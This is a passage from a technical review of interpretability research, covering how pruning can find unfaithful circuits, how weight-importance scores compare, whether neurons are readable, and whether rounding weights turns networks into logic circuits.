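Layer normalisation can make a small circuit look more capable than it is. Transformers use it to rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it and again before the final prediction, dividing the stream by roughly its typical size. Suppose 50 nodes each add 0.1 to the score of the right word, for a total of 5, and the typical size of the stream is 10. After division, the score is 0.5. If the search keeps only five of these nodes, they add 0.5, but with most other nodes switched off, the typical size may fall to 1. The score after division is then still 0.5, so the five nodes appear to contribute as much as all 50 did.

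To prevent this, Drori ran the full model on each batch, saved the numbers it divided by, and used them in the pruned model. Circuits became much larger at the same loss. On unseen prompts with two names of the same gender, the circuits did better than under ordinary pruning in the model with 3,072 channels, but worse in the model with 1,024. Drori was surprised by this and suggests that the search settings, tuned separately for each model, may have been lucky in one case and unlucky in the other. Drori still thinks freezing these numbers is right, but it clearly doesn't make circuits faithful on its own.

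The effect can also bias comparisons between models. When Zhang froze the scale in circuits trained on labels, accuracy fell by 22.6 points for the dense model's circuits, 19.2 for those of a 70% pruned model and 11.3 for those of a 90% pruned model, so the dense model's circuits had relied on rescaling the most. Exact freezing sometimes failed, and nine circuits collapsed to zero nodes, because the average activations of removed nodes could make the residual stream far larger than the saved scale allowed for. Zhang therefore divides by the saved scale or the current one, whichever is larger, which prevents the circuit from amplifying its own signal.

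### Zero or the average?

Another commenter was surprised that setting nodes to zero gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages, having generally found the opposite. Drori switched to zeros early on because this improved the trade-off between circuit size and loss, but now thinks averages might have produced more faithful circuits. Those circuits would have needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she".

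The LessWrong post *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* gives an example of how zero ablation can mislead. Zero ablation suggested that a single head was responsible for one SAE feature, but this result disappeared under mean ablation. A second feature dropped by about 30% under both methods, which is better evidence that the head contributes to it.

This makes it harder to apply Drori's results to the OpenAI circuits, which use averages. But averages don't guarantee that a circuit shows what the model does, since Zhang used them and the search still found a rule the model doesn't follow.

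Circuits in ordinary dense models have similar problems. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) studied three published circuits and found that their faithfulness scores depended heavily on seemingly minor details of the ablation. With a more precise method, two of the three were much less faithful than reported. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the inputs on which a circuit's output differed most from the full model's. The same two circuits behaved differently from the model even on ordinary inputs from the task they were meant to explain.

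### Stricter tests

Causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests an explanation of what each part of a network does. Suppose the explanation is that a node carries only the gender of the first name. The researcher runs the model on "when leo went to the shop" but replaces the node's activation with its activation on a prompt about Samuel. If the explanation is right, this should not affect the model's performance. Drori thinks this method is on the right track but may be too strict.

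The method can also be too lenient. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, discusses a critique that found false explanations can pass because errors cancel. For example, if the replacements raise the loss by 0.2 on half of the prompts and lower it by 0.2 on the other half, the average doesn't change. Bushnaq questions why the method compares the two versions of the model by their separate losses. Comparing their predictions on each prompt would expose the errors in this case.

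In a simpler check, Drori also ranked the nodes by how much the loss rises when each is ablated alone, then counted how many of the top 20 are in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active on almost everything and seemed to have no clear meaning, so they may only keep activations in their usual range. Drori isn't convinced that a circuit should include them.

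In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher working on parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simple parts, proposed a different test. Ordinary ablation removes everything outside the circuit at once, so if two important nodes cancel each other out, removing both can have no effect. The researcher suggested letting an adversary choose which outside nodes to remove, looking for the combination that does the most damage. In the example above, removing both A and B changes nothing, but removing only B changes the model's answer, so a circuit that leaves out both nodes would pass the ordinary test and fail the adversarial one.

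*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) splits the weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model into small parts, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes one direction in response. The paper then looks for the parts that make the model predict "her" after "The princess lost", which the full model does with a probability of 0.586. A search that only had to keep that probability high with all other parts off found a circuit of six parts, while one that also had to withstand an adversary kept 150.

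| Parts outside the circuit | Probability of "her", 6-part circuit | Probability of "her", 150-part circuit |
|---|---|---|
| All off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Each turned down by a random amount | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Worst combination the adversary found | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six-part circuit shows some of what the model does. It has two paths, one carrying forward the information that "princess" is female and the other using the verb "lost" to predict a pronoun. These match the two strongest paths in the larger circuit, and the six parts also predict "her" after "The lady lost". But they leave out how the model suppresses other possible words. The larger circuit is also incomplete, since the adversary still lowers the probability from 0.586 to 0.443.

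In a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers write that their result casts some doubt on subnetworks found by most other methods. That doubt seems reasonable for methods that test a circuit only with everything else turned off. It is less clear how strict the adversary should be. With enough freedom, an adversary can break even a faithful circuit by combining many small, random effects in parts that the model doesn't use. Braun and colleagues have not settled this question. Their own decomposition holds up reasonably well after about 20 steps of adversarial search but fails badly after 320.

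### Several circuits for one task

Even if a circuit is faithful, it might not be the only one. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform the two-person task on their own, with every other edge set to zero, and added a penalty for reusing edges from a circuit already found. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both had 100% accuracy but shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in either one. Over 20 runs, the circuits used 7,382 different edges, and only 11 appeared in every circuit.

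Chen and colleagues also found a three-edge circuit that was 86.7% accurate. Removing any one of these edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. Testing edges one at a time would therefore have missed all three. The adversarial test addresses the same weakness, since a part can look unnecessary only because another part compensates for it.

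Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains many working mechanisms for the task, and that researchers should stop treating any one circuit as *the* mechanism. Sheng and Fu similarly argue that preserving a behaviour doesn't single out one circuit. Drori's results suggest that the search itself creates at least some of these mechanisms by deleting parts of the model. One of Chen and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. The least similar pair of circuits found with a method called Edge Pruning shared 6% of their edges when the circuits only had to get the task right, and 34% when they had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word. Chen and colleagues attribute the greater overlap to edges that preserve the model's general output and have little to do with the task. But requiring a closer match to the model also leaves less room for the search to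 create new mechanisms, so the greater overlap may mean that the circuits are closer to what the model does.

Drori hoped that attribution graphs, which trace how strongly features influence one another on a single prompt, would be more faithful because their pruning doesn't directly optimise the task loss. But researchers often build these graphs with cross-layer transcoders, auxiliary networks that stand in for the model's MLP layers and use few features at a time, and these can be unfaithful in a different way. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model that computes its answers in several steps. The transcoder gave the same answers by summing one-step shortcuts, and the usual penalty for using many features encouraged this. The evidence from real language models is preliminary.

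### What this means for sparse training

Drori concludes that the tests show a flaw in the pruning algorithm but have little bearing on whether training with sparse weights is a good idea. This seems right, because the algorithm could also produce false circuits in a dense model. The 16-fold difference in circuit size that Gao and colleagues reported is the finding most open to this criticism, since it comes directly from the algorithm's search. Their account of the bracket circuit is better supported, since its predictions held in the full model.

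Drori proposes finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning algorithm to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits than dense ones. Zhang's corrected comparison of vision transformers comes close to this but covers only models pruned after training, so Drori's proposed comparison could still give a different result.

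## Can pruning tell which weights matter?

The search that Drori criticised looks for the parts of a network that one task needs, but it can find parts that only seem to perform the task. Researchers can instead score every weight by how much it matters to everything the network does, then remove the lowest-scoring weights. They can base the score on a weight's size, the curvature of the loss around it, or its effect on the network's output or loss. Which weights they keep often depends on the score they use, and even the best scores leave far more weights than a person could read.

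### Four ways to rank a weight

Magnitude pruning scores a weight w by its size, |w|. This costs nothing to compute, but it ignores the activations that the weight multiplies.

Optimal Brain Damage, which Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla introduced in 1990, estimates how much the loss would rise without the weight. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by approximately

change in loss ≈ −g × w + ½ × h × w²

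where g is the slope of the loss as the weight changes and h is the curvature, or how quickly that slope changes. After training, the slope is close to zero, because otherwise a small adjustment to the weight would still lower the loss. That leaves ½hw² as the score. A weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 1 scores 0.125, and a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 50 scores 0.25. Magnitude pruning would remove the second weight first, although it matters twice as much.

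The estimate treats each weight separately, which can mislead when weights cancel. In the earlier example of a single unit, senders with activations 2, 1 and 5 fed it through weights 0.5, −1 and 0.1, for a total of 0.5. If 0.5 is the right answer and the loss is half the squared error, the curvature for each weight is the square of its sender's activation, and the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.125. Each score is exactly how much the loss would increase if that weight alone were removed. But the first two weights contribute 1 and −1, so removing both leaves the loss unchanged. Optimal Brain Surgeon, a later method, also uses the curvature between pairs of weights, which captures this cancellation.

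In the Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic use two other scores, effectiveness and helpfulness. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a number, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Effectiveness estimates how much the probabilities would change without the weight, for better or worse:

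effectiveness = ½ × average of Var_p(a)

Here a lists the change that the weight makes to each logit, and Var_p(a) is the variance of those changes when each token counts in proportion to its probability p. The average runs over a large sample of text. If the weight affects only the logit of one token j, the formula becomes

effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of s² p_j (1 − p_j)

where s is the activation of the unit that the weight reads from. A large weight can therefore score very low if token j is never a plausible next token when that unit is active.

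Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is gone. For the same kind of weight it is

helpfulness = average of [log(1 − p_j (1 − e^(−sw))) + sw if token j really comes next]

The value is positive if the weight improves the predictions and negative if it makes them worse. The table compares three invented weights at moments when their sources each have an activation of 1.

| Weight | Size | Probability the model gives token j | How often j really comes next | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
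|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.01% | never | 0.00045 | −0.0001 |
| B | 1 | 30% | 30% | 0.105 | 0.090 |
| C | 1 | 30% | 15% | 0.105 | −0.060 |

Ranking by size puts A first, although A does almost nothing. Ranking by effectiveness corrects this but can't separate B from C, because effectiveness depends on the model's own probabilities and not on the text. Only helpfulness shows that C is harmful. If the model's probabilities are accurate, as they are for B, effectiveness roughly equals helpfulness.

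Helpfulness is the most direct measure, but it takes the most compute. Turner and colleagues computed effectiveness for every weight in one pass over about 537 million tokens, but for helpfulness they mostly had to ablate weights one at a time. A typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so they needed about a billion tokens to tell whether it helped or hurt on average.

### A small model with 331 million virtual weights

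Their model is a transformer with one layer, 1,024 MLP neurons, four attention heads and about 2.9 million weights, trained on English text and code. They rewrote it as connections between units that a person can name, or nearly name: the 4,096 tokens in its vocabulary, the 1,024 positions in the text, the 4,096 possible next tokens, and 4,096 features from a transcoder that replaces the MLP layer. A virtual weight is the direct effect of one unit on another, computed by multiplying the matrices between them. For example, if a token writes 1 and −2 to two channels of the residual stream, and a possible next token reads those channels with weights 0.5 and −1, their virtual weight is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5.

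| Virtual weights from | To | Number (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Current token or position | Next token | 21.0 |
| Feature | Next token | 16.8 |
| Current token or position | Feature | 21.0 |
| Token or position that one of four heads attends to | Next token | 83.9 |
| Token or position that one of four heads attends to | Feature | 83.9 |
| Pair of tokens or positions, for each of four heads | Strength of attention between them | 104.9 |

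There are about 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times the number of real weights. They can't all take the values that would suit the model best, because they depend on the same real weights. For example, the 16.8 million virtual weights from a current token to a next token depend on only 2.1 million numbers, which the other paths also use. Changing one of these numbers to improve a useful connection also changes thousands of other virtual weights. Some virtual weights therefore end up irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour, and researchers call these interference weights.

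Turner and colleagues found a clear case of a large but unhelpful weight in the word ACETYLCHOLINE. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts a final "E". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any next token goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make predictions worse. It does little damage because other paths counteract it, and its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the best weights from "IN". When the researchers ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "T" and "E" came first, and the top of the list contained only plausible endings in capital letters.

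Large weights are sometimes the helpful ones. For example, one feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest weights on Chinese punctuation and on the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights are helpful. Ranking weights by effectiveness can also fail to separate helpful weights from harmful ones. For a feature that responds to the ends of French and other European words, this ranking moved some large, useless weights to Arabic script lower but left harmful weights mixed in with helpful ones.

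In a third case, the negative weights were the helpful ones. The feature fires on the line breaks in lists of declarations in computer code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, which wrongly suggests that it tracks position. The attention layer cancels their effect almost exactly. The weight from the line-break token is small. The attention layer responds about equally at line breaks and other blank space, and strong negative weights from the other blank tokens stop the feature from firing there.

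To see whether the pattern holds across the model, the researchers sampled 1,111 virtual weights at every level of effectiveness. The least effective had almost no effect on the loss, those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In each of the six families of weights, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Size was much less reliable than effectiveness for separating helpful weights from harmful ones.

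### Why tens of millions of useful weights remain

Turner and colleagues then removed the virtual weights from least to most effective and measured the loss on new text. They report the loss in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. A rise of 0.01 nats means the model's probability for the correct next token drops by about 1% on average, and a rise of 0.1 nats means a drop of about 10%.

| Virtual weights kept | Number kept (millions) | Rise in loss (nats) |
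|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 | 0.070 |

Removing about 70% of the virtual weights barely increased the loss, and removing 85% increased it by less than 0.1 nats. But when only 1% remained, roughly as many as the model has real weights, the predictions were much worse. Removing the smallest weights first worked far worse at every level of pruning.

A better score probably wouldn't help much. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% lowered the loss on average. Some of these effects are too small to be sure of, but the share is still tens of per cent when the researchers count only the clear cases. Counting every weight that helps is a strict standard, since most of them help very little. Based on the sample, about 2.4% of the weights, or 8 million, would probably be enough to keep 90% of the total benefit, and 13.6%, or 45 million, would be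 enough to keep 99%. These estimates come from removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could raise the loss more.

The benefit is therefore real but spread thinly across many weights. The sampled helpful weights together contributed about 13 times as much as the harmful ones took away, so even a good filter for interference would not reveal a small, clean circuit. Turner and colleagues suspect that the problem is the choice of units. A language model might use a simple rule such as "after the end of a French word, expect the start of another". If 500 tokens can end a French word and 500 can begin one, the rule takes 250,000 weights when tokens connect directly to tokens. With one unit in between that represents the end of a French word, it takes 1,000. The same model can be dense in one set of units and sparse in another, and pruning can't find the better set.

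### Writing a rule for each weight

In a network trained with mostly zero weights, the remaining weights are few enough to study one at a time. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did this in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* by having a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters. They tested the rules in the whole network, which avoids the problem Drori found with studying a circuit while the rest of the network is switched off.

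1. Set the weight to zero, run the network on a sample of text, and record how much the predictions change at each token.
2. Take the places that account for 90% of the change and give them, with eight tokens on either side, to a language model (usually Gemini 3 Flash).
3. Ask it for a short Python function that picks out those places, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". Collect 100 candidates.
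4. Score each candidate by restoring the weight only where the rule holds, and then only where it does not.

The scoring uses two quantities:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored where the rule holds − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

inverse = the same, with the weight restored where the rule does not hold

The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, and a rule passes if it scores at least 0.75. Suppose the normal loss is 2.3400 and the loss without the weight is 2.3404. If restoring the weight where the rule holds lowers the loss to 2.3401, recovery is 0.75. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.3403, the inverse is 0.25, and the rule just passes. A rule that always holds would get a perfect score without explaining anything, so the researchers also reject rules that hold for more than half the tokens. For a real weight in the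 Python model of Gao and colleagues, the "import" rule had a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%.

The best of 100 rules may have scored well by luck, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim rescored each chosen rule on text that the language model hadn't seen. Their strictest test used ten separate pieces of new text and accepted a weight only if its average score was clearly high enough.

| Model | Passes on the original text | Passes on one new text | Passes robustly |
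|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, children's stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, children's stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These are shares of the nonzero weights in the MLP layers. Replacing Gemini with other language models changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the four models. The new text mattered most for the dense models, where many apparent rules depended on the sample. Individual dense weights also have smaller effects, which makes any rule harder to confirm, but the sparse models still did better when the researchers compared weights with effects of similar size.

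Both models of children's stories have the same architecture, so the number of weights with a robust rule can be compared as well as the rate. Out of 100,000 weights in the MLP layers, the sparse model keeps about 2,000, of which about 190 would have a robust rule. The dense model would have about 1,500. Sparse training removes most of the weights that people can't explain, leaving about 1,800 instead of 98,500, but it doesn't seem to produce more explainable ones.

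Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights fail the strictest test. Some may have no clear role, but others fail because the rules are so limited. Nearly all the rules look at one token and perhaps its neighbours. None covers information that must be tracked over a longer stretch of text, such as whether a string is still open, although the quotation-mark circuit in the same Python model depends on it. The rules also can't express meaning, such as whether a phrase refers to a person. Even a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes, and the new text used for testing was of the same kind as the original.

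### Looking for better units in a dense model

Sparse weight decomposition (Yan et al., August 2026) searches for a better set of units in an existing dense model. It replaces a weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. A single unit between A and B can replace many direct connections, as in the French rule above.

Choosing the nonzero entries of A and B raises the question of which weights matter all over again. Yan and colleagues solve

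minimise the average of ‖hW − hAB‖², with at most K nonzero entries in A and B together

where h is the layer's input on a sample of text. The approximation can thus be poor for inputs that the layer rarely receives. A second version uses no text and simply keeps AB close to W. With the number of nonzero entries at a quarter of the original, the version without text was closer to W, with an error of 37% compared with 42%. But the version fitted to real inputs predicted text better. Being close to the original weights is not the same as behaving like the original model, for much the same reason that a weight's size is a poor guide to its effect.

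The researchers also checked that sparsity was responsible for the smaller circuits. Factorisations with dense matrices in place of A and B can reproduce W exactly, but the resulting circuits needed more edges. The units are partly interpretable. In a circuit for comparing numbers, four of the six units they examined responded to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to syntax or names. Ablating a single unit in an attention head redirected most of the head's attention to the first token of the prompt. However, units in the first half of an MLP layer often interact through the nonlinear function, so a reader can't always treat them separately.

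Parameter decomposition, the method behind the 150-part circuit for "The princess lost", goes further by learning the parts. Braun and colleagues train the parts so that they add up to the original weights, apart from a small remainder, and so that each input needs as few of them as possible. They also require the model to withstand the adversary described earlier, a stricter condition than Yan and colleagues impose. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim object that such parts may partly reflect the objective used to find them. The raw weights of a sparse model avoid this problem, but the model must first be trained to be sparse.

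### The case for neurons

Some researchers think that all this effort is unnecessary because the neurons of ordinary dense models are already readable. Arora and colleagues provided some of the first evidence. They looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B, a dense language model, that make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". They scored each neuron by

importance = (change in activation between the two sentences) × (rate at which the answer changes with the activation)

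They estimated the second factor by treating each nonlinear step as a fixed multiplier, which is more accurate here than the usual method and takes one calculation instead of ten. They then tested the chosen neurons in the unmodified model.

About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and without them the preference nearly vanished. Features from an SAE did no better. Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse because they used the layer's output, where a weight matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Circuits built from the neurons themselves were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from that output. In a harder task, where the model must find a city's state and then that state's capital, Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons for the separate steps and changed the answer by altering them.

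Cammarata argued in October 2026 that most neurons which seem to mix unrelated concepts have a common theme. The neuron for cat faces and car fronts responds to V shapes, including those in flames and fox faces. Another neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this spread to related meanings recursive generalisation. It makes neurons harder to label than a single word would suggest, but they don't need to be untangled first.

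In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. The new essay's estimate for a larger, newer model was about 90%, but Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures are not comparable. According to the Hindustan Times, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. This comparison is better because the model is the same, but the standard for a readable neuron has also changed. IBTimes UK reports in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* that Neel Nanda thinks the new standard is too loose.

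Later studies tested the neurons in more practical ways. Tigges and colleagues, who work with Cammarata, had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Using a description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, although the passages where it didn't fire were random text, which is fairly easy to rule out. When they replaced a neuron's activity with activity predicted from its description, they recovered 73% of the possible benefit. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Each fact involves many neurons, but these generally represent concepts related to it. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers.

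The number of neurons needed is still a problem. Tigges and colleagues tested only one model when they ablated weak activations and the loss rose by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Within each family of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token, and the largest needed about 286,000.

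### Readable neurons do not make the weights readable

Even if every neuron had a clear description, the connections between them might not make sense. The virtual weight from "IN" to "utions" is useless even though it links two tokens, which need no interpretation. Turner and colleagues chose a one-layer model partly so that a bad choice of features could not explain the result.

Neuron studies mostly avoid the problem by examining one text at a time. A neuron contributes its activation multiplied by its weights, so an inactive neuron contributes nothing, however large its weights are. This approach works well for explaining a particular answer. Interpreting the weights themselves is more ambitious, because a weight is the same for every input, and understanding it requires knowing whether the two units it connects are ever active together in a way that matters. With 286,000 neurons in use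 on a single token, there are about 41 billion pairs, minus those within a layer, which don't connect directly.

A good label for a neuron can also leave out what its weights do. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined a neuron in the sparse Python model that fires mostly on numbers. "Detects digits" is a fair label for it, but the rules for its nine nonzero input weights distinguish between one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. In the dense models they tested, a neuron has far more input weights, and hardly any of them have a rule that holds up.

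Readable weights are more useful for predicting how a model will behave on unfamiliar text than for explaining what it does on a given text, which may not require them. Turner and colleagues' scores are averages over the training text, and a weight with no effect there could still have one elsewhere if the paths that normally outweigh it are missing. They have not measured how often this happens, and they say that effectiveness and helpfulness do not scale well to the largest models for most kinds of weight.

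## Does rounding weights to a few values make a network readable as logic?

Weights are hard to read partly because they can take so many values. If every weight were −1, 0 or 1 and every unit were either on or off, each unit would be a logic gate, and engineers already have good tools for simplifying and checking logic circuits. In September 2022, Am8ryllis proposed building language models this way in *Sparse trinary weighted RNNs as a path to better language model interpretability*. Researchers have since turned several kinds of small network into logic or short programs. The results are often easy to check but get hard to read as the task grows. A recent conversion of two pretrained language models lowered their accuracy by about eight points.

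### From weights to gates

The proposal uses a recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads text one token at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each token to the next. Researchers can feed it a token and watch how the state changes. The plan has four steps:

1. Round the weights to −1, 0 or 1, with as many zeros as possible.
2. Force every activation to be on (1) or off (0).
3. Replace each unit with gates that add up its inputs and compare the total with a fixed number.
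4. Run software that simplifies the resulting logic.

The network then becomes a finite state machine, a device that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them by fixed rules. With 100 on/off units, it has 2^100 possible states, or about 10^30. That is too many to list, so a person would have to read the gates instead.

The decimals in a weight might not matter. For example, a unit with three on/off inputs and weights 0.93, 1.08 and −0.97 fires when the weights of its active inputs add up to at least 0.5. If the weights are rounded to 1, 1 and −1 and the threshold is set to 1, the unit fires for the same input combinations.

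| x1 | x2 | x3 | Original total | Rounded total | Both units fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.08 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.01 | 2 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.97 | −1 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.04 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.04 | 1 | yes |

The two units give the same output for every input. Both fire when at least two of these are true: x1 is on, x2 is on, x3 is off. Written as (x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND NOT x3) OR (x2 AND NOT x3), this rule takes six gates. The equivalent form (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x3 AND (x1 OR x2)) takes five, and simplification software looks for reductions like this across the whole network.

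Zero weights matter more than the simplification. A circuit that counts how many of its inputs are on needs roughly five gates per input, so a layer of 1,000 units with 1,000 nonzero weights each would take about 5 million gates. With 10 nonzero weights per unit, the same layer would take about 50,000.

Am8ryllis expected that researchers could apply a SAT solver to the logic form. A SAT solver is a program that either finds an input that makes a logical formula true or proves that none exists. Am8ryllis also expected that a sparse, simplified circuit would tend to split into mostly independent modules, but admits in a footnote to the post to having no solid argument for this, only a vague intuition that a network has to destroy information to generalise. The pruned networks described earlier support this idea only modestly, since most were just slightly more modular than their shuffled copies.

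### What rounding can lose

Rounding doesn't always work as well as it does in the table. Suppose a unit has four on/off inputs, x1 to x4, with weights 1.0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and fires when the weighted sum reaches 1.1. It fires when x1 and at least one other input are on, or when x2, x3 and x4 are all on. Rounding the weights gives 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the sum never exceeds 1 and the unit never fires. The rounded unit is wrong for 8 of the 16 input combinations. Lowering the threshold to 1 makes the unit a copy of x1, which is wrong for only 2.

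No choice of −1, 0 and 1 gets all 16 cases right, because x1 needs a larger weight than each of the other inputs, and theirs must be above zero. Weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1 with a threshold of 3 would work. A ternary network, one whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1, can do the same by adding a second unit that copies x1 and giving all five inputs a weight of 1. Coarser weights can therefore require extra units.

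One of the main objections to the post came from a commenter who thought that a coarser network would need many more neurons to compete with the best models and would be no easier to interpret. Am8ryllis replied that most of the ternary weights would be zero and that simplification would remove more of the logic, so a network with more weights might still end up with fewer gates. Another commenter guessed that the network might need 10,000 times as many weights but saw this as a possible strength, because each weight would do fewer things and be easier to label.

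Charlie Steiner objects in *All of Am8ryllis's Comments + Replies* that the small bits are useful because they keep overlapping features from interfering with one another. Suppose three units represent four features. Feature A turns on units 1 and 2, B turns on 2 and 3, C turns on 1 and 3, and D turns on all three. If activations can add up, A and B together give 1, 2, 1, and A and C give 2, 1, 1. Every pair gives a different result, and none matches D alone, which gives 1, 1, 1. If the units can only be on or off, all six pairs give the same state as D alone, so later layers can't distinguish these cases.

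Am8ryllis answered that there would be plenty of room for features, since they could sit at the corners of a cube, and ten on/off units have 1,024 such corners. That is true when one feature is present at a time, but Steiner's point is about combining features and separating them again. Am8ryllis added that if rounding did prevent superposition, this would be welcome, and the network could have more units.

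A small experiment has since tested part of this question. It repeated a well-known toy experiment on superposition, in which a network has to pass 20 features through 5 neurons and recover them. The new version used BitNet, a design for language models with one-bit or ternary weights. The results were broadly similar to those of ordinary networks. When each feature was present about 3% of the time, the BitNet version stored a similar number of features with less overlap, and the features that did overlap formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. The two kinds of network also behaved much alike in a larger test with 400 features and 30 neurons. The experiment's author warns that this is too little work for strong conclusions. The experiment also let activations take many values, so it doesn't cover the on/off case that worried Steiner.

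### Features with more than two values

Gao and colleagues tested on/off features more directly in their sparse Python models. After extracting the circuit for a task, they made each node output one of two values, depending on whether its activation was above or below a midpoint. They introduced this switch gradually while adjusting the two values, then measured how much worse the circuit performed.

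Many circuits survived, although the results were noisy. Models with more weights but the same number of nonzero ones were generally easier to convert. Models with more nonzero weights were also easier to convert, which is the opposite of the result for circuit size. Am8ryllis's plan needs both very sparse weights and on/off activations, and these may conflict. One possible reason is that a node with few connections has to send more information through each one, which it can do by varying the strength of its activation.

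Some nodes that didn't fit the on/off form were still understandable. One node in the bracket circuit has three levels, one each for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. The values of other nodes, especially the keys in attention heads, increase steadily through the text, so the head attends more to recent tokens.

Such nodes can still become logic if several on/off units replace each one. Two units are enough for the bracket node, one for "inside at least one list" and one for "inside at least two". A key that rises at every step of a 256-token text would need 255 units of this kind. Eight units could store the position as a binary number, but the circuit would then need extra gates to compare positions. Either way, the logic version has more parts than the original and may be harder to understand than "this number grows with position".

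### Coarse weights do not force a simpler method

Ternary language models have sometimes performed about as well as ordinary models of the same size, so rounding doesn't have to make a network much worse. It might also push the network towards a simpler way of solving its task. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (Li, 2024) tested this on addition modulo 113. A simple program would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more. Ordinary transformers instead learn to represent each number as a rotation and combine the rotations, like adding hours on a clock face.

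Li trained a one-layer transformer with weights of −1 and 1, and another with −1, 0 and 1. To get ternary weights, the method divides each weight by the average absolute weight, rounds the result, and limits it to the range from −1 to 1. For example, the average absolute value of 0.9, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.8 is 0.5. Dividing by it gives 1.8, 0.4, −0.2 and −1.6, which round to 2, 0, 0 and −2. After limiting, the weights are 1, 0, 0 and −1.

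Both networks also seemed to learn rotation-based methods. The binary network was harder to interpret than an ordinary one because its internal patterns were noisier, and the ternary network fell in between. Li argues that this is to be expected, since an ordinary network could already use ternary weights if they led to a better method. Li adds that training still works by small adjustments, so it is unlikely to find a fundamentally different algorithm. The experiment covers only one toy task. It also doesn't test a complete logic circuit, because Li had to leave the first and last weight matrices at full precision for the network to train.

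The RNNs in Am8ryllis's plan are harder to round because they apply the same weights at every step. If those weights make the state 1% larger each time, it grows about 20,000-fold over 1,000 steps. *Hadamrnn* (Foucault, Malgouyres and Mamalet, 2025) avoids this by building the weights from Hadamard matrices, which contain only 1 and −1 and have rows that are perpendicular to one another. Multiplying by a rescaled Hadamard matrix doesn't change the length of the state. The resulting binary and sparse ternary RNNs performed about as well as the best full-precision ones on several small benchmarks, and could copy information across 1,000 steps.

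### Extracting programs from small networks

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao et al., 2024) converts trained RNNs into Python programs using a method called MIPS. MIPS also rounds numbers, but it first searches for a form in which rounding makes sense.

1. Train RNNs of different sizes on a task and keep the smallest that gets every test example right.
2. Rewrite the state in simpler coordinates without changing the network's outputs, and round any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
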